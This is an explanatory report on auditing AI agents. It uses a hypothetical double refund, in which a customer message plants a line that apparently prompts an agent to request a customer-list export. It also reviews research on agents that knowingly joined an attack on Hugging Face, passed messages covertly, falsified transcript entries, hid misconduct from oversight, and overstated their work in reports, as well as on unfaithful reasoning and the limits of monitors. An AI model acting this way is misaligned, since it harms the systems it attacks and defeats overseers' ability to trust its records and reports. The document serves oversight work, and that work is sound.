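B's claim was valid if A's lease had ended and nobody else had claimed the task since. The board gave A a lease until 09:10:00 and recorded no renewal. B claimed the task at 09:10:20 and received fencing number 2, one higher than A's, so no other claim came between them. Both times come from the board's clock, so differences between clocks can't affect the comparison.

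The missing renewal is the weak point, because the board might have accepted a renewal without recording it. The desk can check whether the board recorded renewals for other tasks between 09:00 and 09:10. If it recorded dozens but none for T-417, a recording fault is unlikely. The authorisation server also checked the board before issuing B's token, but this shows only that the board returned the same result at the time.

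If A and B had shared one key, the refund and both refused requests would all have carried the same credential, so the desk could not have established which agent made each call, or whether someone else with the key had asked for the customer list. The gateway could not have identified the calling agent either, so it would have had to accept whatever fencing number the caller supplied.

Credentials can also link the records of two organisations. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

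The matching credentials alone would have left some doubt, because unrelated attackers can use the same leaked credential. OpenAI's report describes the match as evidence that a single incident was possible, and the account and server name as further support. An unrelated attacker would have been unlikely to leave all three traces.

The refund desk can compare token identifiers with its payment provider in the same way. If the two companies need to compare a secret that has no identifier, each can compute a keyed hash of it with an agreed key, and they can compare the hashes.

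### Ordering events when clocks differ

Suppose the payment service's clock runs about 65 seconds fast, so it records B's refund at 09:13:06. The gateway received A's refund request at 09:13:00, so someone who sorted all the records by time would probably conclude that A had been paid. The token identifier shows that the payment was B's.

The desk can estimate the difference between two clocks from any call that appears in both logs. If the gateway sent the request at time g₁ and received the reply at g₂, and the service recorded the call at time s on its own clock, then the service's clock is ahead by an amount d, where:

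s − g₂ ≤ d ≤ s − g₁

For B's refund, g₁ is 09:12:00, g₂ is 09:12:02 and s is 09:13:06, so d is between 64 and 66 seconds. If another call gives a range of 65 to 68 seconds, d is between 65 and 66. Combining the ranges assumes that d stayed constant, so the desk should use calls from around the same time and check whether anyone reset a clock between them.

The desk can order some events without a clock. A reply can't come before its request, and the record of B's refund lists the refused export as the preceding event. No such link connects B's refund with A's later request, because the agents worked separately. To order those two, the desk has to rely on the gateway's timestamps, which are a minute apart.

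METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team looked for places where the real time appeared in a transcript, such as the output of a date command or the timestamp on a fresh reply from a web server. It then estimated the times of the actions in between by spacing them evenly. If the real time appeared at 10:00 and again at 10:10, with nine entries in between, the method would place the entries a minute apart, even if one of them had taken eight minutes.

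The team tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and predicting each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. This test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the test provides little evidence about long stretches without any.

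OpenAI therefore also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. The team had read the times of ten actions directly from the transcript, and these were right to within a few seconds. Its estimates for the other ten were right to within a few minutes. The estimates were accurate enough to establish which day an agent joined the attack, but not the order of events at the refund desk, where the double refund took less than three minutes.

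### Testing rival explanations

The desk should write down the possible explanations before it reads the transcripts closely, and work out which records would differ between them. A's late request has two obvious explanations. A may have stalled and resumed, or it may have noticed B's refund and tried to obtain another. In the second case, A's transcript should contain some sign of B's refund before the request. If it instead contains nothing between 09:00 and 09:13, and the host machine's log shows that the program was paused for most of that time, a stall explains the request.

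The export request needs more work:

| Explanation | What the desk should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| B misread a tool's description | B's transcript shows it looking for one customer's record, and agents make the same request on tasks without the planted line |
| B followed the planted line | B received the line before making the request, and agents rarely request the export when the line is absent |
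| Someone else used B's credential | The gateway's log has a request that is missing from B's transcript, and B's host machine made no matching connection |

If B's transcript contains both the request and the refusal, a stolen credential becomes unlikely. The other two explanations may both fit the transcript, since B could have read the line and also misunderstood the tool. (A further possibility, that B knowingly went beyond its task, requires evidence about its reasoning that access logs don't contain.)

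The desk can separate them by rerunning the task with simulated tools, using the saved text, instructions and model version. Agents vary from run to run, so the desk needs several runs with the planted line and several without. Suppose agents request the export in six of ten runs with the line and in none of ten without it. If the line had no effect, the chance that all six requests would fall in the first group is about 0.5%. With three requests instead of six, that chance would be about 11%, and the desk should do more runs before drawing a conclusion.

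Anthropic used a similar method in its September review. Its researchers restarted models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed some of the evidence and observed whether the models acted differently. When they added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often. Such experiments show how a model tends to respond to a piece of text. They can show that one explanation of the 09:11 request is much more likely than another, but they can't prove what caused that request.

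### Estimating what is missing

The records should show how many refunds the company paid, but only if none are missing. T-417 is small enough to check in full. The payment service's ledger has one refund on order 88213, and the gateway's call numbers have no gap. The customer database's log, which would include a read that bypassed the gateway, shows no read of the full list that morning. For a question that covers thousands of tasks, the desk would have to check a random sample, as in the earlier comparison with the shipping system.

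METR had to sample because there was so much data. OpenAI's copy of the storage area that contained the message board had about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages, and 87% of those were fragments of 5,855 files that agents had split up to fit the board's length limit. In total, there were just over 70,000 distinct messages and files, so counting each entry as a message would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17.

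The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also confirmed that the 18.8 million entries left out of the analysis didn't look like deliberate communication.

To check how complete the final set of transcripts was, they drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for the action that wrote each one. The search found the action for 93 messages. For six others, it found only an agent that had probably written the message or a script that had written it. In several of these cases, the transcript ended too early or had lost a stretch of activity when the agent's machine was reset. The search could not trace the remaining message to any agent.

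METR concluded that its transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the message board's activity, and captured a bit over 90% of the activity itself. With 93 successes in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, suggested that the resets had removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which fits the result.

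The 90% figure applies only to activity on that board, because the sample came from there. Agents also exchanged some messages and files elsewhere. The investigators' scans suggested that this was a small share, but the sample could not measure it.

### How well models can read the records

An investigator can read all of T-417's records in an afternoon. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, reading 1,300 of them would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

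Researchers have tested whether language models can read logs in place of people to find what caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people had marked the agent responsible and the step that, if corrected, would have led to success. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step.

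Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current models, but the gap between the figures is still instructive. With only two agents, as in T-417, a random guess at the agent would be right half the time, while finding the right step among 80 calls is much harder. The test also assumes that an agent caused the failure. In T-417, the decisive step behind the export request may have been the customer's message, or the desk's decision to pass that message to an agent unfiltered.

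METR's more recent evidence comes from a real investigation in which agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. The team used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and rated the most relevant entries from 1 to 5. Other agents then read and summarised the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest.

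These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so their summaries could make its conduct look better than it was. They were hard to check because they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for some searches the investigators lacked the time to use much of it.

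Another weakness was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped with the analysis, was also one of the two models the team was investigating. METR saw no case in which the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A company can reduce this risk by also using a model from another developer and comparing the results, although both models may make the same mistake.

METR judged that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation couldn't have been done in the available time without AI. The refund desk can use a model to search six months of logs for tasks that resemble T-417. A person should then check the original records for each important finding, to catch false alarms, and for a random sample of the tasks the model dismissed, to look for cases it missed.

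### Recovering authorship when logs are missing

Sometimes an agent's output survives without the log that named its author, for example because someone pasted the text into an email. Nian and colleagues report testing a method for such cases, called implicit execution tracing. While an agent generates text, the method slightly shifts its word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later use these patterns to estimate which agent wrote each passage.

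In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers from the text, its agent-level accuracy was 21.51% to 24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the alternatives they tested. Without identifiers, the method would therefore be wrong more than three-quarters of the time, which is far too often to hold anyone responsible for an action.

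It would also be of little use for T-417, where the main evidence is a payment and two refused requests, which contain hardly any text to hide a pattern in. The method might help show which agent wrote a confirmation email, but the desk would have to set it up before the agents wrote anything and give each agent its own key. It would also need control over how the model chooses its words, which companies that rent a model from a vendor often lack. A company that can arrange all this could more easily keep a proper log.

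### Reporting findings with their confidence

According to Nian and colleagues, a defensible audit verdict has five parts: the action, the context in which it happened, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well protected the supporting record is. For the export, the desk could write:

"At 09:11:20, during the second attempt at T-417, agent B requested an export of the customer list. Version 12 of the duplicate-charge template does not allow such exports, and the gateway refused. B was acting under the authority of the head of customer support and had received a customer message asking for the list. The gateway signed its record of the request, and the auditor holds a checkpoint that covers the record."

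The report should give a separate level of confidence for each finding, since one overall rating would hide the differences between them.

| Finding | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company paid one $60 refund, which B requested | Gateway and payment service agree on the token, call number and amount | High |
| A requested a second refund after its lease had lapsed | Gateway's record, supported by A's transcript | High |
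| B's claim was valid | Lease times and fencing numbers on the board | High, provided the board recorded renewals |
| Nobody exported the customer list that morning | Gateway's refusal, and no read of the list in the database's log | High, provided the database logs every read |
| The planted line led B to request the list | Order of events in B's transcript, and reruns with and without the line | Moderate |
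| No other customer sent a similar line | Search of the task texts that the desk still has | Low, because the desk has deleted most older texts |

Readers can see from each condition in the table what would change the finding. If someone later discovers that the database doesn't log reads by administrators, for example, the desk will know which conclusion to reopen.

A report should also avoid distinctions that its evidence can't support. METR combined two kinds of message in its charts because its software could not reliably tell them apart. METR also disclosed that OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

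Early findings may need correcting. Anthropic published its first account of the security-test incidents in July to inform the public quickly, and in September it withdrew some of its claims about what its models had believed. The desk can also report early, telling its managers on the first day that the gateway refused an export and that the company paid one refund. It should not name a cause until it has finished the reruns, and it should keep each version of the report so that readers can see what changed and why.

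## What access limits and logs can and cannot show

As with T-417, an investigator can usually be more confident about events than about their causes, because events are easier to record. The table lists eight claims an investigator may want to make about an agent, from best to worst supported.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What commonly defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| This credential made this call | The service's own log, with the token's identifier | Someone could have edited the log |
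| This agent made it | A credential that only this agent holds, and a matching call in its transcript or host log | Agents share a key, or a thief took the token and its signing key |
| This principal authorised it | A token that names the principal, and the template or approval behind it | The token allows more than the principal meant to allow |
| It broke a stated rule | The rule's wording at the time, and every field the rule depends on | The rule is vague, or the log lacks a field |
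| Nothing else happened | Records that cover every route to the service | Unlogged routes, deleted records and searches that miss entries |
| Something misled the agent | Repeated runs with and without the suspect text | Too few runs, or a model that is no longer available |
| The agent intended it | Signs that the agent took a limit into account and went past it | Reasoning that leaves out what drove the choice |
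| It will not happen again | A tested fix, and records from after the fix | New wording, a new tool or a new model |

The order can change from case to case. For example, a desk whose agents share one key might be able to prove that a planted line misleads its model without knowing which agent made each call.

### From the credential to the broken rule

The first claim needs almost no interpretation. The payment service logged B's refund under token 9a40d5, so the claim is wrong only if the log is wrong.

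An agent consists of a model and the program around it, and either can start a call, so the model did not necessarily choose every call made under the agent's credential. Suppose the program automatically resends a request when the reply gets lost. The service receives two requests under the agent's credential, but the transcript contains only one because the model never chose to send the second. The agent made both calls, but it would be misleading to attribute both to the model, and the fix for the second call belongs in the program.

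Investigators can easily overstate the third claim. B's token shows that the head of customer support authorized the desk to make this kind of refund, but not that they knew about order 88213. Investigators should therefore report whether the principal gave the desk a general power, approved the template or approved this particular payment, because only the last means that a person decided to make the payment.

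For the fourth claim, the investigator has to distinguish a refused request from a broken rule. The duplicate-charge template prohibited exports, and the gateway enforced that limit. Whether B broke a rule by asking depends on B's own instructions. If they included "never request the customer list", the request itself was a violation. If they didn't mention the list, B only made a request that was refused. An investigator who counted every refusal as misconduct would record the most misconduct for agents working under badly designed templates.

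### "Not permitted", "could not" and "did not"

"Agent B had no access to the customer list" can mean that B was not permitted to open the list, that B was unable to open it, or that B did not open it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The template alone shows that B was not permitted to export the list. But a written limit, such as the token's `max_amount` field, has no effect unless the service enforces it.

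To show that B could not export the list, the desk needs tests in which the gateway refuses the export. It also needs good reason to believe that B had no other route, such as a direct connection to the database, a second token or another agent with wider access. In the earlier example of T-418, agent A couldn't open the list but filed a task that led B to export it. Each route the desk closes strengthens the claim, but tests cover only the routes somebody thought of.

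In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI meant its agents to be isolated from one another. According to METR, they exchanged messages through a shared package repository, which took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Someone who reviewed only the permissions would have concluded that the agents couldn't communicate.

The claim that B did not export the list depends on the customer database's own log. The claim can be true even if B had full access, and an agent with very little access can still use it to do harm. If a customer asks whether their details leaked, "we found no read of your record in a log that covers all reads" is a better answer than "our agents aren't permitted to do that".

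### What a clean log is worth

A clean log is evidence of innocence only to the extent that misconduct would have appeared in it. If a hidden export would appear in the log with probability c, then finding none multiplies the odds that one took place by 1 − c.

Suppose the desk thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that some agent had exported the list that month:

| Chance that the log would contain the export | Chance of an export after a clean log |
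|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The right value of c is the coverage for the action in question, which can be far lower than the average. The gateway might record 99% of ordinary calls but none of those that bypass it. An investigator who used the 99% figure when looking for a concealed export would be much too confident in the log.

A clean result also depends on how well the investigator searches the log. If the log would contain 95% of exports and the search finds 80% of those, it would find only 76% of all exports. A clean result would then cut the odds that an export happened to about a quarter of their earlier value, not a twentieth. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, faced this problem when it used monitoring software to count models' attempts to cheat in its tests. The institute revised the monitor several times and checked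 it against examples people had identified by hand. It still called its counts lower-bound estimates because the monitor might have missed some attempts.

### Misled or mistaken?

The gateway's record of the refused export is consistent with two explanations. B may have treated the customer's request for the list as an instruction. Or B may have wanted to check whether the customer had a second account, misread the export tool's description and chosen it by mistake. In both cases B reads the payments on order 88213, requests the export under its own token, is refused and carries on with the refund, so the recorded times, credential and policy decision are identical.

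The call's arguments might have helped show why B requested the export. A request limited to one customer's name would suggest a mistaken lookup, while one that included an outside address from the complaint would suggest that B was following the complaint. But if B specified no filter and no destination, the record doesn't support either explanation over the other.

The reruns described earlier, with and without the planted line, can show whether the line or the tool's description caused the export request, but a single run is weak evidence because the model's behaviour varies. Suppose that, in runs without the line, agents would request the export 2% of the time if the line was the cause and 30% of the time if the description was. One such run with no request has a 98% chance in the first case and a 70% chance in the second, so it favours the line as the cause by only 1.4 to 1. Ten in a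 row would favour it by about 29 to 1. If misreading the description led to the request in only 10% of runs, ten runs without a request would favour the line by just 2.3 to 1, so the desk needs more runs when the behaviour is rarer.

The desk should also vary the tool's description, because the line and the description may have worked together. With 20 runs of each combination, the number of export requests might look like this:

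| | Original tool description | Clearer tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Planted line kept | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Planted line removed | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

These invented results suggest that the line led to the requests. If the clearer description had reduced the 12 requests to one, the requests would have depended on both the line and the description, and the desk could have prevented most of them by changing either.

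Reruns also require the original model. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. A refund desk that rents a model would have the same problem if the vendor retired that version before the investigation. Results from a newer model would be weak evidence about the old one.

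### Whether visible reasoning reflects what drives an answer

B's transcript may include the model's visible reasoning, often called its chain of thought, and a reviewer might try to settle the question by reading what B wrote there before the request. Researchers have tested how far such reasoning can be trusted by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

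Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. The rate also varied by hint and was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user and are probably the closest match to a customer's request. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The refund desk should therefore keep the reasoning as well as the agent's closing comment on the ticket.

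For T-417, this means that a mention of the line in B's reasoning is much stronger evidence than its omission. If B wrote "the customer wants the list, so I'll export it", that is good evidence for the first account. If B's reasoning doesn't mention the line, the value of that omission as evidence depends on the model. If a model's reasoning mentions 25% of the influences on it, it would omit the line in three out of four cases where the line was the cause. At 90%, it would omit the line in one out of ten such cases.

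These rates are only rough guides. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The models are older than the current generation, and they were answering multiple-choice questions, which is unlike handling a refund. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. An agent probably needs its reasoning when it matches two charges across several records, but it may not need any when it calls an export tool.

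A second test checks the stated reason. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own statements, describes changing the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and seeing whether the behaviour changes as that reasoning implied. If B wrote that it needed the list because the customer might have two accounts, the desk can rerun the task with a record showing that the customer has only one. If agents still request the list, the stated reason probably did not drive the request.

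Imperfect reasoning can still help overseers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that when training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning may contain information that a model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. But that advantage may be shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let overseers catch an agent's bad behaviour were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

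Transcripts can also contain false entries. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 7% of the transcripts they examined in the Hugging Face case contained falsified entries, all of them small in scale. This is another reason to rely mainly on records that the agent couldn't write to.

### How accurately agents report their own actions

An agent's closing report is easier to check than its reasoning, because it describes actions that should have left a trace. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the code of a billing service. Most models did each of the five tasks 20 times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The researchers then compared each final report with the files that had entered the model's context.

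Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, even though reading one line counted as reading the file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

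The team designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to all work. But similar problems appear in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, the most common problem was overstated success. One agent reported that it had repaired a database, but its code discarded every instruction meant to create the tables.

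Even with the transcripts, the researchers couldn't classify 56 of the 395 withdrawn claims, because the records didn't show the state of the work. An agent's admission that it was wrong doesn't show this either, since the admission is another self-report.

Agents' reports are far more accurate when their work has a definite test. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents translated advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. Of 2,969 final reports on whether the agent had succeeded, 2,959 agreed with independent grading, and the other ten falsely claimed success. A plausible reason for the difference is that a proof checker accepts or rejects the work, whereas an agent can skip the last file in a folder without noticing.

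A more capable agent doesn't always give more useful reports either. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The stronger one solved 290, and 80.7% of its claims to have finished were correct. The weaker one solved 113, and only 44.9% of its claims were correct. But the weaker agent reported failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did. An investigator who judged one agent's reports by the other's record would be badly wrong.

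The refund desk can check an agent's claim "I refunded $60" with the payment service. It can verify the claim "I checked for other duplicate charges" only if the gateway recorded which payments the agent read.

### Inferring intent

An agent can make a false report without lying. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site that the researchers had set up to send a forged success message. The model did not check the order's status before reporting that it had finished. Its report was false but matched the message it had received.

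According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable mental state. Courts usually infer the mental state from conduct and circumstances, and an investigator has to do much the same with an agent. The distinction is useful even if no court treats the agent as a person, because a company would respond differently to an agent that overlooked a limit than to one that disregarded it.

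METR found good evidence that agents in the Hugging Face case knowingly exceeded their tasks. The agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assignment. Repeated attempts to get around a refusal would also be evidence of knowingly exceeding a task, especially if the agents tried different routes.

B's conduct shows little of this. It asked for the export once, accepted the refusal and completed the refund. If its instructions didn't mention the customer list, it had no limit to disregard until the gateway refused. This weighs against a determined effort to get the list, though making only one request doesn't rule one out. The desk should report that it found no evidence of intent, and explain that its records could have shown persistence but not a motive that left no trace in B's words or actions.

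Henry argues that investigators should look inside the model, because a transcript is the system's description of itself. Researchers can already examine some of the internal calculations behind a model's output. But Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including the long chains of reasoning common in agents. A company that rents its model also usually has no access to the model's internal calculations.

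### Whether it will happen again

After an incident, managers usually want to know that it won't be repeated. No record of the past can prove this, because it is a prediction about both the gateway and the agents. The desk can be fairly sure that the gateway will refuse the next request to export the list, because it can test the rule directly and rerun the test after every change. The desk has much less reason to believe that no agent will make the request.

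Suppose the desk adds a warning to its agents' instructions and reruns T-417 300 times, and no agent requests the export. The desk can then be 95% confident that the true request rate is at most about 1%. If ten tasks a day contain a similar line, it could still see about one request every ten days. This estimate assumes that future complaints resemble the one tested, but an attacker can try different wording.

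Agents may also behave differently in tests than in normal operation. Smyth and colleagues call this a major threat to current safety benchmarks, and tried to reduce it by using natural prompts. The refund desk can also use natural prompts in its tests, and can keep counting refused exports in normal operation after the fix. It should restart the count when it switches to a new version of the model.

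### The dispute over what logs are worth

Nian and colleagues hold that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". In their terms, a system is accountable if an auditor can determine whether it followed its policies and who was responsible if it didn't. It is auditable if it keeps enough reliable evidence for the auditor to do this. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) similarly argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI in general must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

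Under that definition, the claim is close to a truism, because nobody can assign responsibility using evidence that doesn't exist. The claim is weaker under the everyday meaning of the word, since a customer who is owed $60 can hold the company to account without knowing which agent failed. Logs matter more inside the company, where somebody has to decide whether to replace a template, a tool or a model, and in disputes between companies whose agents both handled the transaction.

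The most serious objection is that auditing can give false assurance. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to argue that under stronger auditing, the violations that still occur are better hidden. Gans and Holden cite the Hugging Face case, in which many agents already had the answers they needed but kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they had got those answers. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Expecting oversight changed the agents' behaviour, but much of the change was attempted concealment.

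In Gans and Holden's model, even rare audits deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts at concealment and agents can't learn in advance which cases will be audited. If agents can erase the evidence, deterring them requires making concealment harder or reducing what they gain from a violation, for example by giving them credit for stopping. The refund desk can meet both conditions by keeping a log its agents can't edit and choosing cases to check at random. But it can't set the penalties, because the company that trains the model decides which behavior training rewards. Audits are therefore mainly a way for the desk to find problems, and it shouldn't count on them to deter misconduct.

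Another objection is that logs record harm only after it happens. Nian and colleagues answer a version of it, that blocking bad actions matters more than auditing them. They agree that blocking matters a great deal, but say companies still need explanations for blocked actions and records of allowed ones. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) adds that companies can't contain what they can't see, and that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

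Records can also prevent harm if somebody reads them in time. Henry quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, if it had been running in July. OpenAI was judging its own tool after the event, but the estimate suggests that the delay came at least partly from how the company used its records.

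*When Agents Act Unwatched* raises the privacy objection described earlier. Nian and colleagues reply that companies should design the evidence better, for example by recording selectively, redacting and encrypting, but they haven't shown which methods would work. The ranking of claims suggests where to compromise, because the first four mostly need identifiers, amounts and policy decisions, which reveal fairly little about a customer. Explaining why an agent acted usually requires the text of the complaint and the agent's reasoning. If a desk keeps identifiers for years and text for 30 days, it can still establish what happened after the text is deleted, but it usually can't explain why the agent acted.

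A remaining problem is that logs contain more than people can read. METR's investigators faced this and had to rely heavily on what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". Better instructions may help such agents. Yang, He and colleagues built a checker that uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of false claim to compare an agent's report with the record of its work. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The reports covered coding sessions, so the result may not hold for other kinds of work. A checker that reads only the transcript also can't detect actions missing from it.
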